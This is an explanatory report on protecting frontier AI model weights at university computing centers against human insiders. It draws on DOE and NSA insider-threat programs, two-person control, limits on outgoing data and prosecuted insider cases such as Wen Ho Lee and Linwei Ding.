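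The task force recommends that each agency set up a central team, called a hub, to look at different kinds of records together. For example, personnel staff might know that an employee has just lost a promotion, the guards that he has started coming in at night, and the network staff that he is copying more files than usual. Each office could reasonably ignore what it knows, but a team with all three facts would probably want to talk to him.

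Much of the hub's information comes from user activity monitoring, the recording and review of what a person does on a computer system. The official definition covers any action, at any time, on any device that accesses US government information. Monitoring software can capture keystrokes, screenshots and copies of files. The standards require agencies to be able to monitor users this way on all their classified networks.

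The Department of Energy set up its program in 2014 and went beyond the executive order's requirements by also covering threats to people, buildings, equipment and nuclear material. Its central Analysis and Referral Center collects reports and monitoring data, and refers anything that looks wrong to a working group of counterintelligence, physical security, cybersecurity and personnel security staff at the site concerned. The program monitors more than 13,000 federal employees and more than 120,000 contractor employees.

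For 2017, the Department reported about 250 unclassified security incidents involving insiders and considered about 100 serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system or leaving a secure area unattended. In one malicious case, an official took nearly $500,000 in bribes and went to prison for 18 months. The figures fit RAND's view that people with no bad intent cause much of insider risk, although careless people are easier to catch than deliberate ones.

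### What auditors found at the Department of Energy

In May 2023, more than eight years after the program began, GAO found that the Department still did not meet seven of the 26 standards. Since 2015, four independent reviewers had given it about 50 findings and recommendations. One reviewer, a NASA team, stopped its review in 2021 because the Department had made so little progress on its earlier advice.

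Some of the failures were administrative. The Department had produced no annual report since the one for 2017 and could not confirm that every cleared employee had taken the required training. More seriously, it did not fully monitor user activity on all its classified networks, and officials could not judge the size of the gap because they did not know how many stand-alone classified networks the Department had.

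GAO traced the trouble partly to a divided organization. The senior official in charge worked in the security office, while the hub belonged to the counterintelligence office, which reports separately to the Secretary of Energy. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023), published two months earlier, reports that the senior official had no classified account for receiving the hub's referrals. He also told inspectors that he lacked the clearance to enter the intelligence office's rooms. He relied on the hub's deputy director to tell him about the worst cases.

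The hub also depended on the sites to share what they knew, but they did so inconsistently. One reason, its director told inspectors, was that contractors in the local groups were afraid of losing the contract. A university that hosted a company's weights would have the same motive to keep quiet, because the developer might take the weights elsewhere if it learned that an administrator was behaving oddly. A hosting contract could reduce this fear by promising that prompt reports would not count against the university.

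GAO made seven recommendations, and the Department agreed with all of them. In December 2024 it issued a revised order that puts the hub under the senior official, gives each local group 14 duties instead of four, and spells out what contractors must do. By May 2026, GAO had closed five of the recommendations. The other two, on tracking independent reviewers' advice and working out the program's staffing and funding needs, remain partly open. GAO closed several of the five because the new order contains the right instructions, so the closures don't show that contractors now report more than they did.

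The standards cover classified networks, so they would not protect a company's weights on an open research cluster. Department officials told GAO they planned to extend monitoring to all unclassified networks by 2027.

### Logs at a university computing center

University computing centers normally have no hub that combines personnel and computer records, but they do keep computer logs. Practice varies, but on large research clusters the login system typically stores the account name, the time and the network address the user connected from. The scheduler, which assigns computing tasks to machines, usually records who ran each task, when, for how long and on how many processors. Transfer services often log the names, sizes and destinations of files that users move off the cluster. A separate log may list the commands that administrators run with special privileges.

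Few centers log every time a program opens a file, because a busy cluster opens millions of files a day and logging them all would slow down the storage system. Logging reads of the weights folder alone is still practical, since far fewer programs should be reading anything there, and that log would take the place of an inventory.

Administrators read these logs to find faults, divide up computing time and investigate stolen accounts. The campus security office may receive automatic warnings about known kinds of attack. Professors usually see only totals for their groups. It is seldom anyone's job to check whether an authorized user is behaving unusually. The center would not normally hear from human resources that an employee faces dismissal, or from a department that a student is about to be expelled.

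The government's monitoring software is suited to office computers, where people type and open documents themselves, so copying it would not solve this problem. On a research cluster, a user submits a script that may run unattended all night. A recording of the user's keystrokes would contain the command that started the script but little about which files it then read. Records of file access and transfers are more useful for protecting weights and intrude less on users.

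Researchers would still have reasons to object. Logs can reveal an unpublished idea to the center's staff, some of whom may work with a competing group. Researchers who study people have often promised them confidentiality. Students could worry that a supervisor would use the records in a dispute, and foreign students could worry that reviewers would look at their activity first. University of California faculty protested in early 2016 when they learned that the president's office had arranged to monitor traffic on campus networks after a cyberattack on UCLA's hospitals. Many objected mainly to the secrecy.

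A center can meet many of these objections by monitoring the weights folder instead of particular people. If it records every access to that folder, the monitoring creates no new records about a chemist who never opens it. The center should also tell users what it records, how long it keeps the records and who may read them. Someone outside the center should check how the reviewers use the records.

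### AI tools for detecting insiders

Few centers could afford staff to read such logs all day, and software companies offer AI tools for the job. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) assessed these tools for nuclear sites. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the Department of Energy laboratory where all three worked, published the report in May 2026. They reviewed research papers, government reports and commercial products, and judged each kind of tool against a National Institute of Standards and Technology framework for AI risks. They did not test any tools.

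Their main conclusion is that nobody should use AI to predict who will become an insider threat. Cases are too rare to train or test a system properly, and a false accusation can ruin a career. They would let AI supply information to professional evaluators, who would make the decision.

They are most skeptical of systems that score each person's trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is a subjective judgment with hardly any data to check it against, and they warn that poor performance may be insurmountable. Software that finds a specific item in someone's records, such as a conviction, is easier to evaluate because a person can check whether the item is correct. Continuous vetting uses software for this narrower task.

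Other tools learn what normal behavior looks like at a site and flag departures from it. In one experiment cited in the review, an algorithm was 99 percent accurate at detecting signs of weapons-related activity in a simulated research reactor. The review cautions that even this accuracy can be inadequate because insiders are so rare. The software may also treat cultural differences or neurodivergent behavior as suspicious, and a manager could use it to harass or punish someone.

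Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to trust a system's output even when it is wrong. Baweja and colleagues therefore want each alert to show which behavior triggered it, and a varied group of people to review it. They also want sites to maintain ordinary observation by colleagues, who notice things that sensors don't record.

A baseline of normal behavior would be hard to learn on a research cluster. A student who starts a new experiment may read the weights a hundred times more often than she did the week before, and many researchers work at night before a deadline. Administrators' work is more regular because backups and updates follow a schedule, so a baseline might work better for them.

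A fixed rule may detect the theft of weights as well as a learned one. A center could raise an alert whenever more than a small amount of data from the weights folder leaves the machine, then check the transfer against a list of approved transfers. A reviewer can understand such a rule and explain it to the person whose transfer caused the alert. At a small center, however, the only people with the skill to review the alert may be the administrators the rule is partly meant to monitor.

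## Two-person rules and limits on what one person can do

Two-person control requires two authorized people for a sensitive action, so that one dishonest or careless employee cannot copy a model's weights alone. Monitoring can reveal copying only after it has happened. To limit what one person can do, a facility can also reduce the number of people with access or slow the rate at which data leaves the machine. These measures still work if vetting approves the wrong person.

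### From missile crews to system administrators

The US military adopted two-person control for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In the control centers for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their launch keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another control center normally has to do the same before a missile will launch. Two people must also be present throughout maintenance on a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong.

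The Department of Energy applies the same principle to plutonium and highly enriched uranium at its sites, where two authorized people work together and keep each other in view. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, spent evenings alone in his containment area, which a two-person rule would have forbidden.

The rule also spread to encryption keys, which, like model weights, can be stolen by copying. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years until his arrest in 1985, and the military then tightened two-person handling of its most sensitive keys. In 2013 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, imposed a two-person rule on its system administrators. The security technologist Bruce Schneier cites Walker as a precedent for that rule in *NSA Implements Two-Man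 Control for Sysadmins*.

### How the rule works in a room and on a computer

Physical two-person rules usually start by controlling entry. *Dual Authorization for Physical Access*, a control in the public Secure Controls Framework catalog, covers safes, high-security cages and similar areas that open only when two authorized people use separate cards, keys or PINs. One of them could leave after entry, so a stricter rule requires two people to be inside, in view of each other, for as long as anyone is there.

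In a machine room, the second person also has to understand the work. A guard watching a technician can see her pull out a drive but may not know whether it was the faulty one.

On a computer, the second person usually approves a request instead of watching the work in person. Suppose a storage engineer needs to move a model's weights to a new disk system. She submits a request that lists the files, the destination, the reason and the time she needs. The software sends it to a colleague on a list of authorized approvers and rejects any approval from her own account. If he agrees, the storage system allows the transfer, records both names and cancels the permission when the time runs out.

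The protection a two-person rule gives depends largely on what the colleague approves. If he approves a two-hour session with full privileges, the engineer has unilateral access for two hours. If he approves a particular script that he has read, and the system will run only that script, she can't do anything else. Reading scripts takes longer, but a center seldom needs to move or back up weights, and it could have most of the scripts reviewed in advance.

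A facility can also divide an encryption key among several custodians so that none can unlock the files alone. The standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, if the key is 7, the facility could draw the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and give three custodians one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and find the 7, but one alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require three custodians, they use a curve instead of a line.

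Splitting the decryption key among custodians protects the weights in storage. To run the model, the custodians have to combine their shares, and an administrator may then be able to read the weights from memory. Split keys therefore protect backups and idle copies better than a model in daily use.

### The NSA after Snowden

The best-documented attempt to apply two-person control to system administrators began after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave classified documents to journalists in 2013. Snowden had worked as a system administrator, a job that lets one person access a computing center's systems alone. The Department of Defense Inspector General later reported that he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

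That July, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter called the leak "a failure to defend our own networks." According to The Independent's *NSA to tighten security in wake of Edward Snowden leaks*, he announced that administrators would need a colleague with them whenever they accessed sensitive intelligence. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said the agency now locked the server rooms that held such data and required people to enter in teams of two. He expected the change to take time because about 15,000 sites needed it. The Pentagon and the other intelligence agencies were to follow after the NSA's pilot.

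Alexander also planned to eliminate 90 percent of the NSA's administrator positions by moving to a cloud system that would transfer and store data automatically, The Washington Times (2013) reported. The NSA employed or contracted with about 1,000 administrators, according to HuffPost.

The NSA turned these plans into a program of 40 measures called Secure-the-Net, due by June 2015. That month it told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked the Inspector General to check. In 2016 the auditors examined seven measures on privileged access, meaning the use of accounts with more power than ordinary work requires. They visited NSA headquarters, NSA sites in Texas and Utah, and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University.

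The auditors judged that the NSA had carried out two of the seven measures effectively and two partially, and had failed on three. The two-person rule for data centers and machine rooms was one of the partial successes. At three of the four sites, including the university laboratory, the auditors found unlocked server racks, which made the rule depend entirely on the second person paying attention. The NSA also had no guidance on managing the rack keys.

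The NSA did worse at reducing the number of people with privileged access. Before the leak it did not know how many there were, and it could no longer produce the spreadsheet it had used to count them. In the summer of 2013 it withdrew privileges from some users and made them reapply with a justification. It then reported a reduction, but the auditors considered the new count only a starting point, and the number rose consistently afterward. The NSA also said it had reduced the number of data transfer agents, the people allowed to move files on removable media, but that number then rose for a year.

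Censors removed the numbers from the public version of the audit, but the auditors credited the NSA with removing privileges from people who did not need them. The auditors counted all privileged users, so their findings do not show whether Alexander reached his 90 percent target for administrators.

The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. A senior NSA technology official told them that the agency had focused more on taking action than on assessing specific risks. The agency replied that it had needed to act urgently, that its progress was "a good news story," and that nobody could eliminate insider risk completely. The auditors accepted the last point. They also acknowledged improvements but concluded that the program had not fully met its aim (Government Executive, 2017).

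The NSA's inspector general continued to find fault with the agency's two-person rule. The office's first unclassified overview, released in July 2018, listed the rule among the agency's weaknesses, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same criticism a year later. The inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 still listed two-person controls as "not properly implemented for data centers and equipment rooms," and its report for the same months of 2022 used the same words.

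The repeated sentence summarizes many inspections and doesn't give the number of failing sites, so the problem may have been limited to some of them. Even so, the NSA had not finished after nine years, despite having staff with security clearances, a large budget and orders from its director. A university that promised a developer two-person control should expect the developer to inspect the racks.

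### The wording in the standards

NIST lists two-person control in SP 800-53, its main catalog of security controls, as AC-3(2), Dual Authorization. The control requires two authorized people to approve an action before it goes ahead. Each organization chooses which "privileged commands and/or other organization-defined actions" it covers, according to myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization*, an online copy of the entry. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and tells organizations to consider the risk of delay where public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response.

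An organization could fill in the blank with deleting backups, leave out copying weights, and still comply. NIST does not include AC-3(2) in its low, moderate or high baselines, the standard sets of controls for federal systems, so an organization has to choose to add it. SP 800-171, which many universities follow for controlled unclassified information, does not require dual authorization, though SP 800-172, a supplement for more sensitive cases, does. A developer that wants two-person control at a hosting facility should therefore name the control in the contract and list the actions it covers, starting with reading, copying, moving and changing the weights.

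Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard for frontier AI lets organizations choose which actions require dual authorization, but emphasizes operations that involve the protected models or the keys to them. At least one "SenL-5 custodian," a person from the most thoroughly vetted of the draft's five staff tiers, must take part in the dual authorization of any weight operation. The organization must enforce this technically, through split keys or an approval workflow.

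They consider the rule particularly important because private companies cannot vet people as deeply as a government can. Requiring one of the two people to be a custodian prevents two lightly vetted employees from approving each other's requests, though the other person may have had a lighter check.

The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times in areas where anyone can physically reach the protected models. Only SenL-5 staff may enter these areas without an escort. Everyone else, including a vendor's engineer, needs a SenL-5 holder with them throughout and a log of what they do. On a strict reading, a single repair visit could occupy two of the facility's most thoroughly vetted people.

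### Limits on outgoing data

Approval rules work only if people use the approved route. To cover other routes, Thiergart and colleagues propose using hardware to limit how fast data can leave the isolated network that holds the weights. The limit applies even if nobody notices an attempt to take the weights.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. Transferring them would take about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary at a research center, and about 185 days under a cap of one megabit per second. That cap would still let through roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text a second, at four bytes per token, which is enough for thousands of people to read a model's answers at once.

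The cap relies on the weights being much larger than anything researchers need to take out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and call for other controls where it isn't the case. It often wouldn't be in interpretability research, because recordings of a model's internal activity can be larger than the weights. They suggest processing such data inside the isolated network and taking out only the results.

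Transfers too large for the cap would have to be carried by hand on encrypted drives, so the center would need the two-person rule there as well. The cap also doesn't stop someone from removing a drive from a rack.

Some developers have described similar measures for their own systems. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that access to the storage holding its research models' weights needed approval from more than one person, and that its research network could send data only to preset destinations. In May 2025 Anthropic announced two-party authorization for access to weights as part of stronger security for its most capable model at the time, along with early limits on outgoing bandwidth. It said the size of the weights helps defenders because large transfers are easier to spot and block.

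Neither company published how many people could approve access or how low its limits were, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the controls are. The controls also protect only the developer's own systems, so a facility hosting a copy of the weights would have to build its own.

### Fewer people, or two people at a time

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much each measure could help. Suppose 50 people at a facility have unilateral access, and each independently has a 0.2 percent chance (an illustrative figure) of being a malicious insider.

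If each person independently has a 0.2 percent chance of being malicious, a group of 50 has a 9.5 percent chance of including at least one malicious person (1 − 0.998^50). If the facility cuts the group to 10, the chance falls to 2.0 percent.

Alternatively, the facility could keep all 50 people and require two of them for every operation on the weights, so that a theft needs two insiders. The chance of no insiders among the 50 is 90.47 percent and the chance of exactly one is 9.07 percent, which leaves a 0.46 percent chance of two or more.

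| Arrangement | Chance that enough insiders are present to take the weights |
|---|---|
| 50 people, one is enough | 9.5% |
| 10 people, one is enough | 2.0% |
| 50 people, two needed | 0.46% |
| 10 people, two needed | 0.018% |
| 50 people, two needed, better vetting halves each person's chance | 0.12% |

Vetting reduces the risk of theft more when it is combined with two-person control. Suppose vetting halves the chance that each staff member is a malicious insider. The total risk then falls by half if one insider can carry out a theft, but to about a quarter if a theft needs two, because both have to get past the vetting.

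Two-person control looks better than reducing the number of people with access, but it depends on working software and attentive colleagues. Someone without access can't misuse it, whatever their colleagues do. In a second piece on the NSA, *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier similarly argues that limiting the number of trusted people is the best defense. RAND also recommended authorizing fewer people and keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. In 2024 it reported that AI companies had not widely adopted these measures but could do so within a year.

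The NSA's experience suggests that a facility should first count everyone who could gain access to the weights, including vendors with remote accounts and former students whose accounts still work. It could probably reduce that number most by removing direct access for researchers who only need a model's answers.

### Why two insiders are seldom independent

The 0.46 percent figure is too high in one respect, because two insiders who don't know about each other cannot cooperate. But the errors that make it too low are probably larger.

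A foreign intelligence service that knows the facility has a two-person rule has a reason to recruit two people, and it may use the first to find the second. Friends, couples and people with the same grievance may also act together. If one in ten malicious insiders has an accomplice in the group, the chance that the group contains two cooperating people rises from 0.46 percent to about 1.4 percent.

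At universities, one member of a pair often has power over the other. A graduate student may not feel able to refuse a request from the professor who will write her references. A facility could bar people from approving requests by anyone who supervises them and choose the second approver from another department.

Approvers also get used to saying yes. Someone who sees dozens of legitimate requests a month and never a bad one will probably stop reading them closely. If approvers let one request in five through unread, a lone insider making a single request has a one in five chance of success, and the total rises to about 2.3 percent. The risk would be higher if the insider could keep asking, so a refusal should alert someone outside the group.

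Centers can reduce the problem by keeping requests few and specific, since people read three requests a week more carefully than 30 a day. They can rotate approvers, as NIST suggests, and occasionally send a test request that an attentive person would refuse.

The most serious gap is that an administrator who can change the approval system's settings, create accounts or edit its log may not need a second person at all. If four of the 50 can override the system in this way, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is 0.8 percent, which is higher than the 0.46 percent for the whole group under two-person control. At a small center, the cluster's administrators probably run the approval software too.

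The developer is well placed to run the approval system for a hosting facility. Its staff could hold one share of the key and approve requests for weight operations, and a copy of the log could go to a server that the facility's administrators cannot change. The university might not like giving an outside company a say in how its cluster runs. It could instead use its central security office, if that office's staff have no privileges on the cluster.

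### Nights and weekends at a small center

Schneier estimated that two-person control can double personnel costs. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness, and keeping two on duty takes about ten. At an assumed $150,000 a year per employee, including benefits, the second person adds about $750,000 a year. Many university centers have one operator at night, or nobody, with an administrator on call at home.

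Large agencies can also lack the staff for two-person checks. In 2021 the NSA Office of the Inspector General reported that a system for assigning surveillance targets to collection sites did not have enough staff to carry out these checks consistently.

Reducing the number of people with access makes a two-person rule harder to staff. Ten people could cover a single post in pairs all week, but they would have no time left for other work. A center therefore has to decide which night work involves the weights, and very little should. If the cooling fails, one operator can shut the machine down, because cutting the power does not let anyone read the weights. If a drive fails, the storage system can normally run on its redundant data until morning.

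NIST's warning about emergencies then matters less, because a lone operator could still stop the machine and would lose only the ability to open the files.

For urgent repairs that touch the weights, a second person could approve a prepared script from home, or from the developer's office in another time zone. Paying someone to be on call costs much less than a night shift. Drive replacements, cleaning and vendor visits would still have to wait until two qualified people were on site, because remote approval does not put a second person in the room.

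Some centers will still want an emergency override that lets one administrator act alone. The override should immediately alert someone outside the center, and the next day that person should review what the administrator did. Centers should use the override rarely, because using it every week would amount to letting one person act alone again.

These rules would delay some research. If a student's experiment needs an administrator to reload the weights on a Saturday night, it might not restart until Monday. The center should warn research groups about such delays before they plan a project around the hosted model.

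## Insider cases at laboratories, universities and AI companies

Federal prosecutors have charged staff at national laboratories, universities and AI companies with offenses ranging from offering nuclear weapons data for sale to lying about a laptop. People accused of spying are often convicted of narrower offenses, so it matters which charges a court accepted. None of the cases below involved the theft of model weights, but many of the accused had jobs like those at research computing facilities.

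Most of the charges come from a few federal laws. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who give Restricted Data to someone not entitled to it. The Espionage Act covers information about national defense, and a person can break it by keeping such information without permission, even if nobody else sees it. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, regardless of who benefits. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Lying to federal officials is also a crime, and often the easiest to prove.

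### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American, joined Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1978 and worked on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. He held a Q clearance. In 1982 he called a scientist at Lawrence Livermore whom the FBI suspected of espionage. The FBI questioned him, gave him a polygraph test and closed the case in 1984, and he kept his clearance.

In 1995 American analysts concluded that China had obtained details of the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Department of Energy looked for the source and settled on Lee, who had access to the design and had traveled to China with the laboratory's approval. The FBI opened an investigation in 1996. Lee gave the FBI some reason for suspicion in December 1998, when he said that Chinese weapons scientists had come to his hotel room ten years earlier and asked him a classified question. He said he had refused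 to answer, but he had never reported the visit.

Los Alamos dismissed Lee in March 1999, two days after The New York Times described a suspected spy at the laboratory. Investigators examined his computer files closely only after his dismissal. They found that in 1993, 1994 and 1997 he had moved weapons codes from the classified part of the network to the unclassified part and copied them onto portable tapes, several of which were missing. Lee said he had wanted a backup of his work and had thrown the tapes away. The FBI searched a landfill but did not find them.

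In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling classified information, many of which carried a possible life sentence. The government never charged him with giving secrets to China or anyone else. A judge refused bail, and Lee spent 278 days in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

The case weakened in August 2000. The lead FBI agent admitted that he had wrongly testified at the bail hearing that Lee deceived a colleague to use the man's computer. A veteran weapons designer testified for the defense that nearly all the information on the tapes was already public, but government experts disputed this. The judge, James Parker, was also considering how much classified material the government would have to reveal at trial.

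On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defense information, and the government dropped the other 58. Parker sentenced him to time served and apologized to him from the bench, saying that the officials responsible for the case had "embarrassed our entire nation."

A Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows found that the Department of Energy's original inquiry was badly flawed. The FBI had accepted that the leak came from Los Alamos, although many people at other sites and in the military also had the information. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that Lee's ethnicity had made him a suspect. Others involved in the inquiry denied this.

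Lee sued the government for leaking his name to reporters. In 2006 he received about $1.6 million, $895,000 from the government and the rest from five news organizations, but he had already lost his career. Some Asian American academics had called on scientists to boycott jobs at the laboratories, which employ many researchers of Asian descent.

Lee did commit a crime, and nobody has accounted for the tapes. But he lost his job and was held in solitary confinement on the suspicion that he had given the W88 warhead design to China, which the government never showed. Because investigators concentrated on who might be a spy, they also missed what he had done. Software at Los Alamos that looked for unusual transfers reportedly flagged his copying in 1993, but nobody followed up. During the espionage inquiry, FBI agents believed they needed a warrant to look at his files, although he had signed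 a form consenting to monitoring.

No second person had to approve moving weapons codes out of the classified system. A reviewer could have asked Lee about the transfers in 1993 without first judging his loyalty. In the same way, a center that logs activity in its model weights folder can ask any user to explain a transfer.

### Other cases at the national laboratories

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist born in Argentina, worked at Los Alamos from 1979 to 1988 with a clearance that gave him access to Restricted Data. His wife, Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, worked there as a technical writer until 2010. In 2008 an undercover FBI agent who claimed to represent Venezuela began talking to him. Mascheroni said he could help the country build a nuclear bomb within ten years. He delivered a 132-page document on a disk and asked for $793,000.

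The government did not accuse Venezuela of any part in this. Mascheroni and his wife pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges including conspiring to pass on Restricted Data. He received five years in prison, and she received a year and a day. He had left the laboratory 20 years before the FBI approached him, so no limit on his access could have stopped him from offering what he remembered. Model weights are easier to protect from former employees because nobody can memorize them. A facility that closes a departing employee's accounts and collects his drives removes most of the risk that he will later sell the weights.

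Roy Oakley worked as a laborer for Bechtel Jacobs, the contractor cleaning up a disused uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He helped break up classified equipment, a job that would have required a clearance. Prosecutors said he took pieces home and tried to sell them to a foreign government. In January 2007 he offered them for $200,000 to an undercover FBI agent posing as that government's representative. Oakley pleaded guilty to disclosing Restricted Data and received a six-year sentence in 2009.

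The site needed better ways to account for classified scrap and to search people as they left. Someone had judged the machinery to be waste, but its pieces still showed how it worked. Failed storage drives pose a similar problem, and the people who carry them to the shredder may be the lowest-paid workers in the building.

Jianyu Huang studied materials at a Sandia National Laboratories nanotechnology center that outside researchers also used. Sandia said he had no access to classified information. In 2012 a grand jury indicted him on five counts of fraud, for allegedly sharing Sandia's research with Chinese institutions, and one count of making a false statement. He had told a Sandia counterintelligence officer that he would not take government electronic equipment on a trip to China, and then took a laboratory laptop.

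Huang pleaded guilty in 2014 to the false statement and to transporting stolen property, the laptop, and received a sentence of a year and a day. The court did not convict him of giving research to China. Sandia had asked him the right question before he traveled but could not reliably check his answer. Lending staff clean laptops for foreign trips and keeping ordinary ones on site would have made the question less important.

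Turab Lookman, a physicist, had worked at Los Alamos since 1999 and held a clearance. Prosecutors charged him in May 2019 with lying three times about the Thousand Talents Program, through which the Chinese government recruits scientists from abroad. They said he had applied for the program and accepted a place, but had denied any involvement in it on a clearance questionnaire, to a background investigator and to a laboratory counterintelligence officer.

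Lookman pleaded guilty in January 2020 to making one false statement to the counterintelligence officer. He received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets. Investigators had asked him about foreign employment three times, and he allegedly lied every time. These clearance questions did not reveal the foreign job, but once the government knew of it, his answers gave prosecutors a crime they could prove. Los Alamos lacked an independent check on outside appointments.

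### Students and visiting researchers

Ji Chaoqun passed the visa screening for foreign students and came from China to Chicago in 2013 to study electrical engineering at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Prosecutors said an officer of China's Ministry of State Security recruited him and asked him for background information on engineers and scientists in the United States, some of whom worked for defense contractors. In 2016 Ji enlisted in the US Army Reserve through a program for foreigners with useful skills. On his security questionnaire he denied any contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years.

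The FBI found Ji while investigating the Chinese officer, Xu Yanjun, and sent an undercover agent to meet Ji in 2018. A jury convicted him in September 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of China, conspiring to do so, and lying to the Army. It acquitted him of wire fraud. He received an eight-year sentence and returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

Ji was the only person in these university cases convicted of working for a foreign government. He was allegedly useful to the ministry because he could identify people for it to approach, and he did not steal any files from his university. A student on a research cluster could do the same without opening the weights folder, because the project's member list shows who has access. The Army relied on Ji to disclose his relationship with the ministry, and he did not.

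Zaosong Zheng, a visiting student from China on a Harvard-sponsored visa, did cancer research at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. In December 2019 he told customs officers at Logan Airport that he was carrying no biological material, and they then found 21 vials of it wrapped in a sock in his luggage. Prosecutors charged him with smuggling and making false statements. He pleaded guilty to making false statements, and in January 2021 a judge sentenced him to the 87 days he had already spent in custody. The laboratory evidently had no inventory that would have shown the vials were missing before he reached the airport.

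Haizhou Hu was a Chinese visiting researcher at the University of Virginia, in a laboratory that simulated how animals swim and fly. In August 2020 officers searched his devices as he was about to fly home and found simulation code that his professor had spent years developing. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets and gaining unauthorized access to a computer, but dropped the case within weeks, after the university told them that he had been authorized to access some of the material.

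The university needed a precise record of which files Hu could open and whether he could take copies home. Many research groups have no such record for their shared folders. A student who downloads a model's weights from a folder she is allowed to read may reasonably think she can keep them, and her university would have trouble proving that she knew otherwise.

The Justice Department counted several of these cases, including Lookman's, as part of its China Initiative. It began the initiative in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage and ended it in February 2022 after critics said it treated researchers with ties to China as suspects.

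### Mining on research computers

In February 2018 the nuclear weapons center at Sarov, a closed city in Russia, confirmed that it had caught some of its engineers trying to use its computers to mine cryptocurrency, which means performing large numbers of calculations in return for digital coins. The center had one of the country's most powerful supercomputers, which had no internet connection for security reasons. According to Russian press reports, the engineers' attempt to connect it alerted the security department, which handed them to the Federal Security Service. In 2019 a court fined one of them, Denis Baykov, 450,000 rubles, then about $7,000. Russian news agencies reported that two colleagues were also convicted.

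Engineers at a weapons center in a closed city had presumably passed thorough state vetting, yet this did not prevent an ordinary attempt to make money. The alarm on outside connections worked, but the center also needed someone to review what staff ran on the machine.

American universities have handled similar incidents quietly. In 2014 the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, reported, without naming the person, that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The mining used more than $150,000 worth of computing time and produced $8,000 to $10,000 worth of coins. The universities ended the researcher's access, and the foundation suspended the researcher from all federal funding. The same year, Harvard found someone mining the cryptocurrency Dogecoin on its Odyssey research cluster and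 permanently barred that person from its research computers.

The published accounts of the two American cases mention no criminal charges. The miners used accounts that allowed them to run calculations, and nobody reviewed what each calculation was for. On a cluster that held frontier weights, a user with that freedom might run the model, without copying it, for purposes the developer had forbidden. Limits on outgoing data would not catch this, so the center would need to review which programs load the weights and how much computing they use.

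### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding's theft of files from Google is the closest case to a theft of model weights that has reached a verdict. He came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for the data centers where it trains and runs large AI models. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the employment agreement and code of conduct he signed but does not mention a background check.

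In May 2022 Ding began copying confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, and he continued for about a year. Prosecutors said he disguised the files so that Google's data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material leaving the network, did not detect them. In the first indictment they alleged that he copied more than 500 files, and in a later one more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the charges did not include model weights.

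In June 2022, a Chinese start-up offered a Google employee the post of chief technology officer. He spent almost five months in China from that October, meeting investors, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company there. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he told Google about neither business. A check at hiring could not have found these ties, which began three years later. Google needed to require staff with his access to declare outside work, and to verify what they declared, for example by searching foreign company registers.

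Google did not notice Ding until December 2023, more than 18 months after his first upload. According to the indictment, as reported in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, he uploaded more files on December 2 and a company investigator asked him why. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He resigned on December 26.

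Days later, investigators learned that he had presented his company at a start-up event in Beijing. They locked his laptop remotely and checked security camera footage, which showed that another person had been scanning his badge at a Google building while he was in China. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

The delay between December 8 and Google's decision to lock the engineer's laptop was damaging. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If TechTarget's dates are right, he did this after promising in writing that the copies were gone. Google had an alert, an investigator and a signed statement, but it left his access in place. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program would have required a supervisor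 with the same doubts to suspend his access.

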